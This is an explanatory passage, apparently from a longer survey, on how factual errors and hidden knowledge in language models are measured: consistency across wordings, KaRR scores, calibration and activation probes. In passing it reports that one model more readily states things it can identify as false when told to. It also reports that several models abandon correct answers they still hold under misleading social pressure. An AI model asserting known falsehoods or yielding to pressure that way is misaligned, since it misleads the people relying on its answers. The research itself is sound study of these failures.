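| Type of fact | False answers |
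|---|---|
| Dates and periods | 34.2% |
| Relations between people or organisations | 31.7% |
| Quantities | 16.5% |
| Places | 12.8% |

Each row is based on about 170 questions, so the margin of error is roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. Dates and relations can't be ranked against each other, but both were clearly harder than quantities and places. Questions about dates have many plausible wrong answers close to the right one, and a person's name gives no clue to their birthday, though it may hint at their birthplace.

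The most common mistake, in 34% of false answers, was confusing two related entities with similar names. Another 28% gave the wrong date, such as a date of death instead of a date of birth. These errors suggest that the model had often learned something true but attached it to the wrong subject or relation.

The researchers also divided the facts into three groups of languages, from those with the most material on Wikipedia to those with the least:

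| Model | English | Middle group | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.4% | 35.7% | 44.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 27.8% | 39.2% | 48.3% |

The language groups may differ mainly in the subjects of their questions, since a person or village from a region with a small Wikipedia will appear less often in training text in any language. The researchers built the questions with Wikidata's English names for the relations, and their example question is in English. The results therefore may not mean that the models are less truthful when asked in a smaller language. Each model declined to answer at most 3.5% of the questions in any group, so declining had little effect on these figures. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors.

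### What chatbots reveal about base models

Nearly all the models in SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and FactNet's test are instruction-tuned, but their right answers are still some evidence of what they learned in pretraining. A model that answers correctly without search most likely learned the fact from its pretraining text, because later training is much smaller and mainly teaches the model how to respond. If Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of difficult questions right, its base model had probably learned most of those facts in some form, although reasoning before the answer and lucky guesses also contribute.

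The wrong answers are much harder to trace back, because whether a chatbot guesses or declines depends heavily on its later training. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when neither can search, and so gives both more right and more wrong answers. A change like this can raise the number of false assertions without adding any false knowledge. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 more often follows instructions to state something it can identify as false if the harm seems low, and those assertions don't reflect false knowledge.

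Base models hardly ever decline to answer. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (Ricco, Onofri and colleagues, 2026), under 1% of 300,000 base-model responses stated that the answer was not known. The error rate of a chatbot that declines half of all questions is therefore a poor estimate of its base model's error rate, because the base model would have answered almost all of them.

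### One question, 150 answers

Ricco and colleagues tested ten base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-32B. They wrote 100 questions about recurring events, such as who won the Tour de France, and asked each question for both 2020 and 2022. Every model answered every question 150 times, with random sampling, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the answers.

On average, 80.9% of the answers were wrong, ranging from 66.4% for Phi-4 to 87.6% for Mistral-7B. This is one of the few large measurements of false answers from pretrained models, but it isn't a general error rate, because the researchers kept a question only if the model had given at least five right and five wrong answers to it, so that they had enough of both to compare. This removed 22.3% of the questions, including all those that a model always got right or always got wrong.

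If the questions removed in the selection were counted, the overall error rate would be between about 63%, if the models had answered all of them correctly, and about 85%, if they had answered all of them incorrectly. Even at the lower rate, the models gave wrong answers more often than right ones.

Other features of the experiment raised the rate. The prompt asked for an extensive answer with added details, and the grader marked a response wrong if it contained any false claim, so an answer with the right winner but the wrong margin of victory would be marked wrong. Responses that didn't address the question also counted as wrong, so the rate includes non-answers as well as false assertions. Some questions had a false premise, such as those about Wimbledon and the Eurovision Song Contest in 2020. The organisers cancelled both events that year, so any answer that named a winner was false.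 When people marked 1,000 of the responses, they agreed with the grader on 87.9%.

Ricco and colleagues conclude that these errors come mainly from a failure to retrieve facts rather than a lack of knowledge, since each model had also produced right answers to the same questions. The selection weakens this argument because it removed the questions with hardly any right answers, where knowledge was most likely to be missing. Five right answers out of 150 are also weak evidence of knowledge. For example, one question asks which team won the NBA Finals, and picking one of the league's 30 teams at random would give five right answers in 150 on average.

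A high share of wrong answers also doesn't mean that a model prefers a particular false one. A model can spread its wrong answers over many alternatives and still give the right one more often than any other, as in the earlier example of the year of Donne's appointment. Wei and colleagues asked several OpenAI chatbots each SimpleQA question 100 times and used the frequency of an answer as a measure of confidence. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. For o1-preview, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal, so an answer that came up in 80% of the attempts was right about 80% of the time.

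## The same fact in several wordings

LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, continues "William Shakespeare worked as a" with "playwright and actor in London". Given the prompt "The occupation of Swan of Avon was:", it writes that the Swan of Avon was a British cargo ship, although the phrase is a nickname for Shakespeare. Dong and colleagues recorded both outputs in their 2023 paper on KaRR. Someone who tried only one prompt would conclude either that the model had learned Shakespeare's occupation or that it had asserted something false about him.

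A model may answer a single prompt correctly by luck, or incorrectly because of an unfamiliar name or clumsy phrasing. Testing each fact in several wordings gives more evidence, but researchers then have to combine the right and wrong answers into a rate. For one set of facts, BERT-large has a false rate of 34%, 52% or 71%, depending on how the answers are combined.

### Agreement and correctness in ParaRel

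In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 relations. Each relation has 2 to 20 templates with the same meaning, such as "[X] premiered on [Y]" and "[X] originally aired on [Y]". The researchers began with LAMA's templates and added paraphrases from an automatic collection, Wikipedia sentences and their own knowledge of English. Graduate students compared a sample of the paraphrases with the original templates and judged 95.5% to have the same meaning.

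The models could answer only with objects that appear in the data for the relation, which ruled out non-answers like "TV". For a fact with *n* wordings, the consistency score is

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{\text{pairs of wordings with the same answer}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The score ignores whether the answers are true. BERT-large, for example, named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that the paper lists. The table below extends this example to four wordings and four invented models:

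| Model | "… is developed by" | "…, a product created by" | "… was created by" | "…, a product developed by" | Consistency | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yahoo | Yahoo | Yahoo | Yahoo | 100% | yes |
| B | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | 100% | no |
| C | Yahoo | Yahoo | Yahoo | Microsoft | 50% | no |
| D | Yahoo | Microsoft | Google | Sony | 0% | no |

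Model B is perfectly consistent but always wrong. Model C is right on three of the four wordings, but its one error makes three of the six pairs inconsistent, which halves its score. Model D would pass a test that used only the first wording.

Elazar and colleagues therefore also report a stricter score, which counts a fact only if the model gets it right in every wording. These are their main results for the 31 relations in which each subject has a single right object:

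| Model | Right in LAMA's wording | Consistency | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 23.1% | 100.0% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |

The program in the first row always names the most common object for the relation, so it is perfectly consistent without using the subject. On the strict score, RoBERTa-large did slightly worse than this program, and ALBERT-xxlarge did barely better.

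BERT-large got 65.7% of the facts right in at least one wording, so its false rate is 34.3% if one right answer is enough. The rate is 51.9% in LAMA's wording and 70.5% if the model must be right in every wording. It got about 36% of the facts right in some wordings and wrong in others.

The strict score also depends on the number of wordings. If a model has an independent 90% chance of getting a fact right in each wording, it will get the fact right in both of two wordings 81% of the time, but in all of twenty wordings only 12%. The consistency score doesn't have this problem because it averages over pairs of wordings. For BERT-large, it ranged from 92% on capitals to 44% on owners.

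Training can raise consistency without making a model more truthful. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base further to give similar probabilities across wordings of the same fact. When they combined this with ordinary word prediction, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% on relations left out of the training, and the strict score rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Without word prediction, consistency reached 80.8%, but accuracy in LAMA's wording fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

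### What a changed answer can mean

A model may change its answer because it never learned the fact. Across three wordings, BERT-large named Microsoft, Google and Sony as the developer of iCloud. It never gave the correct answer, Apple, but its answers varied, so there is little reason to think it had learned a particular falsehood. More likely it had learned only that the answer is a technology company. Its repeated answer of "Microsoft" for Yahoo! Messenger is better evidence of a false fact, although a model that named Microsoft for any piece of software would give the same answers.

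Across all relations, BERT-large gave matching answers for 65.2% of pairs of wordings when it got the fact right at least once, and for 48.1% when it never did. But one right answer is weak evidence of knowledge when there are few possible answers. A model that picked at random from five continents for each of eight wordings would be right at least once for 83% of places.

Wording can matter even when a model can look up the fact. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) tested Atlas, a model that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and other web text before answering. With 20 Wikipedia passages per question, the smaller version of Atlas got 80% of the facts right in LAMA's wording, compared with 41% without them. But even with the passages, its answers to two wordings of the same question matched only 74% of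 the time, and it got just 42% of the facts right in every wording. LLaMA-65B, without passages, had similar scores of 75% in LAMA's wording, 71% for consistency and 43% in every wording.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, looked for signs of this inside the network. They recorded a model's internal state just before it answered a question, and again for versions with a different wording, format, context or language. To measure the state's stability, they removed the shifts that all questions shared and divided the remainder by the typical distance between two different items of the same kind. Among the items that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first answered correctly, those with stable states stayed correct in 83.8% of the other versions, compared with 66.3% for those with unstable states. They measured stability on some types of change and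 accuracy on another, so they weren't counting the same failures twice. The items included mathematics problems as well as facts.

Flaws in the test can also make a model look inconsistent. Hagström and colleagues found that ParaRel's data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, so no single answer could be right for both entries. They removed such duplicates, but in 12 of the 30 relations they kept, some of the possible answers overlapped. If a model gives somebody's birthplace as Glasgow in one wording and Scotland in another, both answers may be true, but they count as a disagreement. Some templates also produced awkward sentences, such as "Anne Redpath died at Edinburgh". These flaws affected the consistency of every model they tested.

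Models still answer inconsistently when the rewordings have been checked for identical meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded questions from SimpleQA and kept only the versions that passed two automatic checks for identical meaning. Human judges reviewed a sample and agreed with the checks on 96.9% of the pairs. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording, but only 25.0% correctly in every wording. The researchers used deterministic decoding, so random sampling can't explain the difference.

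Most of these changes don't show up in the average score. When each question is scored by GPT-4.1's most frequent result across the wordings, the model gets 38.4% right, almost the same as with the original wording. But 11.3% of the questions it originally got right are no longer right by this measure, and 7.2% of the others become right. Each of these changes affects about 4% of all questions, so they nearly cancel out.

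A model that stops answering correctly when a question is reworded may decline to answer rather than assert something false. When Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions for GPT-4o, its share of right answers fell from 19.8% to 17.4%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 19.1%, because it declined more often. Models that nearly always decline look very consistent. Qwen-2.5-7B declined 97.1% of the original questions, and its most frequent result across the wordings differed from its original result in only 1.8% of cases.

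### How KaRR combines the wordings

Unlike ParaRel, KaRR doesn't count matching answers but combines the probabilities from many wordings into one number per fact.

For the fact that Shakespeare was a playwright, the program joins each of his names to each template for the relation, which gives openings such as "William Shakespeare worked as a". After each opening, it adds up the probabilities of the object's names. It then takes a weighted average over the openings:

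$$P(o\mid s,r)=\sum_k w_k\sum_j P_M(o_j\mid c_k)$$

Here each *c* is an opening, each indexed *o* is one of the object's names, and each weight *w* is proportional to the probability the model gives the opening itself. Rare nicknames therefore count for little, so a model can get a high score for Shakespeare's occupation even if it writes that the Swan of Avon was a ship.

This average is the numerator of both ratios in the KaRR formula, introduced in the discussion of T5. The relation ratio divides it by the object's average probability after other relations, the subject ratio divides it by the average for other subjects, and KaRR is the geometric mean of the two. To save computing time, the researchers estimated the denominators from small samples, using four alternatives by default.

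A fact counts as known if its KaRR score is above 22, and a model's overall score is the share of facts that pass. The invented probabilities below show how this works:

| Case | True subject and relation | Other relations | Other subjects | Relation ratio | Subject ratio | KaRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has learned the fact | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 150 | 6 | 30 |
| The model ignores the subject | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 25 | 1 | 5 |
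| The same, but the word is rare elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 500 | 1 | 22.4 |

In the last row, the model gives the word the same probability whoever the subject is, so the subject ratio is 1 and the model shows no knowledge of the subject. The fact still passes because the word hardly ever follows any other relation, and a high relation ratio can make up for a subject ratio of 1.

Common answers have the opposite problem. If "English" has an average probability of 0.5 after "The native language of [X] is", the subject ratio can't exceed 2, even if the model gives the right answer a probability of 1. The relation ratio would then have to be above 242 for the fact to pass.

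### How well KaRR did in its own tests

Dong and colleagues set the threshold of 22 using one model, GPT2-XL. They had people judge the model's knowledge of 200 facts, then chose the value at which KaRR counted the same share of facts as known. KaRR's agreement with these judgments on individual facts is evidence that the score works, but the match in the overall share is not, because the threshold was chosen to produce it.

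KaRR's rank correlation with the human ratings (Kendall's τ) was 0.43, compared with 0.22 for ParaRel's strict score and 0.32 for the plain average probability over a sample of the same kinds of prompts. The difference between 0.32 and 0.43 suggests that KaRR's ratios improve agreement with the human ratings beyond what using many wordings achieves.

KaRR also rejected 95.18% of the facts that people judged GPT2-XL not to know reliably. But GPT2-XL passed on only 12.27% of the facts in the main test, and a program that passed facts at random at that rate would reject about 88% of the facts GPT2-XL did not reliably know, only about 7 percentage points fewer than KaRR.

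To see how much the scores varied with the prompt, the researchers scored GPT2-XL on 4,100 facts with three templates per fact. KaRR's overall score varied least, with a standard deviation of 0.82, slightly below the 0.94 for ParaRel's strict score. The standard deviation was 1.37 for LAMA's top answer and 2.27 for its top ten.

In another experiment, the researchers invented false facts from frequent words. They gave GPT2-XL templates with no subject, as in "was born in", and noted the five most probable words. They then put these words in place of the right objects in up to 100 facts for each of 14 relations. The paper reports how many of the false facts each test counted as known and how far this share was above or below the share for real facts, from which the last column follows:

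| Test | False facts counted as known | True facts counted as known |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, top answer | 3.81% | 3.81% |
| LAMA, top ten answers | 64.29% | 16.98% |
| ParaRel, right in every wording | 2.66% | 3.17% |
| Average probability | 0.00% | 7.54% |
| KaRR | 1.94% | 16.88% |

LAMA's top-answer test accepted true and false facts equally often, and its top-ten test accepted the false ones almost four times as often as the true ones. KaRR favored true facts over false ones by the widest margin.

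The experiment's design favoured KaRR, however. Words that are among the five most probable without a subject will often be among the ten most probable with one, so the top-ten test was bound to accept many of them. KaRR's subject ratio corrects for such words. Other false facts, such as a person's place of death given as the birthplace, might be harder to reject with KaRR.

### One threshold for every model

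Dong and colleagues applied the threshold of 22 to 20 models but had human ratings for only one of them. KaRR uses ratios, so it doesn't change if a model doubles the probability of every answer after every opening. But training may raise the probabilities after only some openings.

Suppose the quiz training in the earlier example doubles the probability of any city after "The capital of [X] is" but has no effect after other relations. The subject ratio stays the same, because its numerator and denominator both double. The relation ratio doubles, so KaRR rises by a factor of √2. A fact that scored 16 before the training now scores 22.6 and counts as known, although the model has learned nothing new about any country.

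WizardLM-13B, an instruction-tuned model, has a higher overall score than GPT2-XL (16.90 compared with 12.27), but much less of its score comes from the subject, which shows whether a model can tell one person or place from another. When the researchers scored the two ratios separately, WizardLM got 50.24 for the relation and 1.13 for the subject, while GPT2-XL got 30.38 and 12.12.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues raised a similar objection in 2025. KaRR can take any value from zero upwards, so a score such as 15 has no obvious meaning, and they argue that KaRR scores are no more comparable between models than the plain probability of the right answer. They also couldn't reproduce KaRR's agreement with human ratings. On 210 of the rated facts, they measured a τ of 0.104 for KaRR, well below the figure for plain probability. This doesn't prove the original result wrong, since they used only a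 subset of the facts and their prompts may have differed, but it leaves KaRR without independent support.

Fitting a new threshold for each model would help, but it would require new human ratings each time, which an automatic score is mainly meant to avoid. KaRR can still rank facts within a single model without a threshold. Using several wordings has better support than the score itself. For most of the methods that Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared, agreement with the human ratings improved as the number of wordings increased from one to five. Three wordings were enough for their own method, a comparison with model-specific false answers.

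### Testing the facts around a fact

A model can also answer a question correctly every time and still change its answer when somebody disagrees. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in 30 out of 30 samples. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%. In one case, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it answered Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agreed on that name.

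The researchers suspected that a fact is more secure if the model has also learned the facts around it, such as the rest of Viana's career. They collected 2,000 facts that don't change over time and used another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to propose related questions about each answer. After filtering and expert checks, each fact had about eight of these neighbours. The score, which they call neighbour-consistency belief, is

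$$S=p_0\,(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_m)^{1/m}$$

where *p*₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly and the other terms are how often it answers each neighbour correctly. Because the neighbours' rates are multiplied, a single gap matters a lot. If a model always gets seven neighbours right and gets the eighth right once in ten tries, the score is 0.75. If it never gets the eighth right, the score is 0.

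Xu and colleagues then took facts that each model had answered with perfect consistency and compared those with the highest and lowest neighbour scores. In one test, other speakers gave a false answer or discussed the wrong person before the model answered. Accuracy fell by these amounts:

| Model | Lowest 35% of neighbour scores | Highest 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
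| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo2-32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

For Qwen3-30B, the difference was much larger between the lowest 5%, where accuracy fell by 51.0%, and the highest 5%, where it fell by 12.3%, but each group had only 36 facts. Even in the weaker groups in the table, accuracy fell far less than it did on the 995 questions in the first experiment, so the size of the fall depends heavily on what the misleading text contains. The accuracy figures exclude refusals.

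The neighbour score may largely reflect how much training text covers a subject. A model trained on many articles about Viana will answer more questions about him, and those articles will also have repeated the main fact more often. In that case, the score would still help find fragile answers, but it wouldn't show that the surrounding facts themselves make the main answer less fragile.

Training on paraphrases did little to keep a model accurate on new facts when the context was misleading. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts it had got wrong, using many rewordings of each question and answer. Its accuracy rose to 92.4%, but was only 30.9% with misleading context. When they also trained the model to give the same answer after a variety of related and unrelated texts, accuracy with misleading context was 60.6%.

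A model that adopts a false answer under pressure may still be able to give the correct one. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, took questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then contradicted it up to four times while promoting a specific false answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct adopted the false answer for 300 of 313 questions. When they asked again, it was right 8.0% of the time in the same conversation and 89.0% of the time in a fresh one. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model adopted the false answer for 62 of 67 questions, but answered all 62 correctly when they asked again in the same conversation.

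The repeated questions differed both in wording and in the text that preceded them, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison with Llama on 46 cases, using the same final question each time. Llama answered 16 correctly after the full argument and 42 when a neutral exchange replaced it. In most of these cases, the model could still give the true answer, and its false assertion depended on the preceding conversation. Both studies used instruction-tuned models, whose training encourages them to take account of what other speakers write, so a base model might respond differently to the same text.

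## Judging a single statement with no false version beside it

Someone checking a sentence in a chatbot's answer usually has no false version to compare it with. Most of the tests so far compare a true statement with a false version in almost the same words, so the effects of length, style and rare names largely cancel out. The perplexity gap in the T5 study relies on this. With a single statement, these effects stay in the score. A model may give the true statement "Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania" a much lower probability than the false statement "Milan is the capital of Italy" just because Dodoma is the rarer name.

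A single statement also requires a threshold, since there is no false version to compare its score with.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The two statements usually have different subjects, so "The capital of Tanzania is Dodoma" may have to score higher than "The capital of Italy is Milan".

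Calibration error measures whether the scores can be read as probabilities. If a method gives 100 statements a score of 0.8, about 80 of them should be true. The usual estimate sorts *n* statements into bins by score and averages the discrepancies:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share true in bin } b-\text{mean score in bin } b\bigr|$$

A method can have a low calibration error without distinguishing true statements from false ones. If half of the statements in a test are true, a method that scores every statement 0.5 has a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is only 0.5. The Brier score helps identify such cases. It is the average squared difference between the method's score and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so this method gets 0.25, while a perfect one gets 0.

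### Three kinds of score

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of scoring a single statement from a model's output probabilities. The simplest use the probability of the statement itself, for example its perplexity, so wording and rare names fully affect the score.

A second kind of score is the probability that the model answers "true" when it is given the statement and asked whether it is true or false. The model may give much of its probability to other continuations, so a normalised version divides the probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". If "true" has probability 0.2 and "false" has probability 0.1, the plain score is 0.2 and the normalised score is 0.67.

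The third kind, which Srey and colleagues propose as a measure of confidence, works in the opposite direction. It compares the probability of the statement after "The following statement is factually true:" with its probability after "The following statement is factually false:". The reasoning comes from Bayes' rule. For a statement *y*, with *T* for true and *F* for false,

$$P(T\mid y)=\frac{P(y\mid T)\,P(T)}{P(y\mid T)\,P(T)+P(y\mid F)\,P(F)}$$

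Dividing the top and bottom by the numerator gives

$$P(T\mid y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad x=\log P(y\mid T)-\log P(y\mid F)+\log\frac{P(T)}{P(F)}$$

The last term is zero if true and false statements are equally common. Nobody knows the real distributions of true and false statements, so the researchers use the model's probabilities after the two openings instead.

These substitutes contain errors. If ε is the error in each log-probability, the difference between the two is

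$$\log P(y\mid T)-\log P(y\mid F)+(\varepsilon_T-\varepsilon_F)$$

An error that affects both equally disappears. If a rare name lowers both log-probabilities by 10, for example, the difference doesn't change. Here is how this might work for the two capitals, with invented log-probabilities:

| Statement | After "true" opening | After "false" opening | Difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoma is the capital of Tanzania | −22.0 | −22.8 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
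| Milan is the capital of Italy | −13.0 | −12.6 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

The false statement is far more probable after either opening, but the true one has the higher score.

Srey and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the calibration error. If the two errors have the same mean and standard deviation *s*, their correlation is ρ, and the assumed share of true statements is right, the limit is

$$\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

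If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the limit is less than a third of what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The proof doesn't establish how strongly the errors are correlated in real models. Errors that differ between the openings remain. For example, a true sentence that sounds like a popular myth could be more probable after the "false" opening.

### Results in eight languages

The test used 48,680 statements, 6,085 in each of eight languages, about animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and scientific facts. Every statement has a translation in each of the other languages, so differences between languages don't come from different facts, as they could in the LLaMA-33B test. The researchers tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of 12 Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures give the AUROC of each method,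 and the last two apply to the contrast between openings:

| Language | Perplexity | Normalised truth judgement | Contrast | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.158 | 0.231 |
| Spanish | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.140 | 0.238 |
| German | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.121 | 0.240 |
| Thai | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.064 | 0.246 |
| Hindi | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.060 | 0.248 |
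| Mean of all eight | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.115 | 0.241 |

Perplexity does surprisingly well in English, probably because the statements are short and similar in form. It would likely do worse on text that varied more in length and style. Most of the contrast method's advantage comes from the subtraction. Averaged over the languages, the difference between the two log-probabilities had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for the log-probability after the "true" opening alone and 0.60 for the one after the "false" opening alone.

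All ten methods were weak in Hindi and Thai, yet the contrast method had its lowest calibration errors in those two languages. Srey and colleagues warn against reading these low errors as a success. The scores cluster near 0.5, and the Brier scores are close to the 0.25 that a constant answer of 0.5 would get.

The method contributes to this bunching because the researchers divide the difference by the number of tokens. If the statement about Dodoma has eight tokens, its difference shrinks from 0.8 to 0.1 and its score falls from 0.69 to 0.52. The score for the Milan statement rises from 0.40 to 0.49. The ranking stays the same, but neither score is very useful as a probability. When the researchers made up to 90% of the statements false while still assuming an even split, the calibration error rose to about 0.4, the same as if every statement had scored 0.5.

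The weak Hindi results don't necessarily mean that the models lack the facts. Srey and colleagues trained Qwen-3.5-4B to give Hindi statements the same contrast score as their English translations, without telling it which statements were true. On Hindi statements left out of the training, its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.71. (The model scored 0.88 in English.)

With plain-text prompts, the normalised truth judgement, which asks the model directly, worked better than the contrast. Averaged over the languages, its AUROC was 0.78 on base models, against 0.74 for the contrast, and 0.75 against 0.68 on instruction-tuned models. The contrast did better only with chat-format prompts, with 0.68 against 0.65 on base models and 0.65 against 0.55 on instruction-tuned ones. The near tie in the overall means comes from averaging three of these four set-ups, leaving out base models with chat-format prompts.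 The contrast's lead in English may also depend on the chat format.

### A model that always answers yes

A model can rank statements well and still give useless yes-or-no answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "yes" to all of them. Its accuracy was therefore 50%, and a false rate based on its answers would count every invalid conclusion as accepted.

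The model scored "yes" above "no" in every case, but by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid (AUROC 0.89). A higher threshold for the margin, which the researchers set using other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81.0%. Four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%, mostly by centring the margins on zero.

The base version of this model also leaned heavily towards "yes", so instruction tuning didn't create the problem. The 4-billion-parameter base model got 91.4% right without any correction. Larger models had other difficulties. An instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters answered neither "yes" nor "no" 113 times out of 1,200. When the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't, the instruction-tuned 4-billion-parameter model almost always ranked conclusions that don't follow above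 those that do in one version of the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.03.

Villuri and colleagues tested logic, but examples also seem to help models judge facts. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether English statements on topics like those in the eight-language test were true, and gave it six worked examples before each one. The model's judgements had an AUROC of at least 0.96.

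### Reading the activations

Researchers can also bypass the model's output. As a network processes a statement, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To build a detector, researchers collect the activations for statements they have labelled true or false, usually at the last token, and train a small classifier on them. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

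$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant that sets the threshold. The language model itself doesn't change. The researchers then test the classifier on statements that weren't in its training data. (How a model comes to develop an internal signal of truth during its own training is a matter for the next section.)

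On the logic task, such a classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 for the model that always answered "yes". The AUROC was at most 0.60 up to the fourth layer and reached about 0.95 by the sixteenth. Part of this performance had nothing to do with logic, because many of the invalid conclusions sounded implausible by themselves. A classifier still scored 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises.

The classifier scored modestly higher than the model's own output, with 0.96 against 0.89 for the smallest model and 0.99 against 0.98 for the largest. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities, and that a badly placed threshold obscures it.

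### Answers that a model holds but does not give

Gekhman and colleagues provide the best evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the reference answer if it was missing. They then compared a linear classifier with three scores based on output probabilities, including a truth judgement. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than any of the three scores did, for every model and every type of question. Its relative advantage over the best of them averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

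One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same number. These are Gemma's scores for four of the answers:

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Truth judgement | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |

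Gemma would usually write "BMW", and it never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The classifier still ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones, but its scores would be no use here for judging a single answer. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would reject all four answers and the truth judgement would accept all four.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the classifier's better ranking, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the answers to a question. But the classifier had an advantage over the other scores because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on labelled answers to about 2,000 other questions of the same types. It may have learned what right answers to such questions tend to look like.

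On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer first even though none of the model's sampled answers was correct, the extreme case mentioned earlier. This limits the classifier's practical benefit, because it can only select from answers the model writes. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the reference answer was always added to the candidates.

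*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found a similar gap in much larger models without using their activations. It counts a fact as stored if the model can complete the Wikipedia passage that contained it, or answer a question placed after the start of that passage. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts. But they failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts when answering ordinary questions without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

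The definitions account for some of this gap. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model correctly answers four questions, two of which ask for the subject instead of the object. The passages, which have a median length of 100 words, may also help a model guess. Still, many of these models' wrong answers are weak evidence that they lack the fact, and even weaker evidence that they have learned a false one.

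### What the classifiers detect

A classifier that separates true from false answers may be detecting something that is only correlated with truth. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that it mostly detects whether the model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person may guess a birthplace, and its activations differ from those behind a correct answer. But a model trained on text in which "Obama" often appears near "Chicago" may write that he was born there, using the same learned association that would correctly complete a sentence about where he worked.

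The researchers separated the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They classed an error as based on a learned association if the change was larger than the average for right answers. Such errors made up 16% of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 wrong answers, but about 29% of its wrong answers on the most popular subjects.

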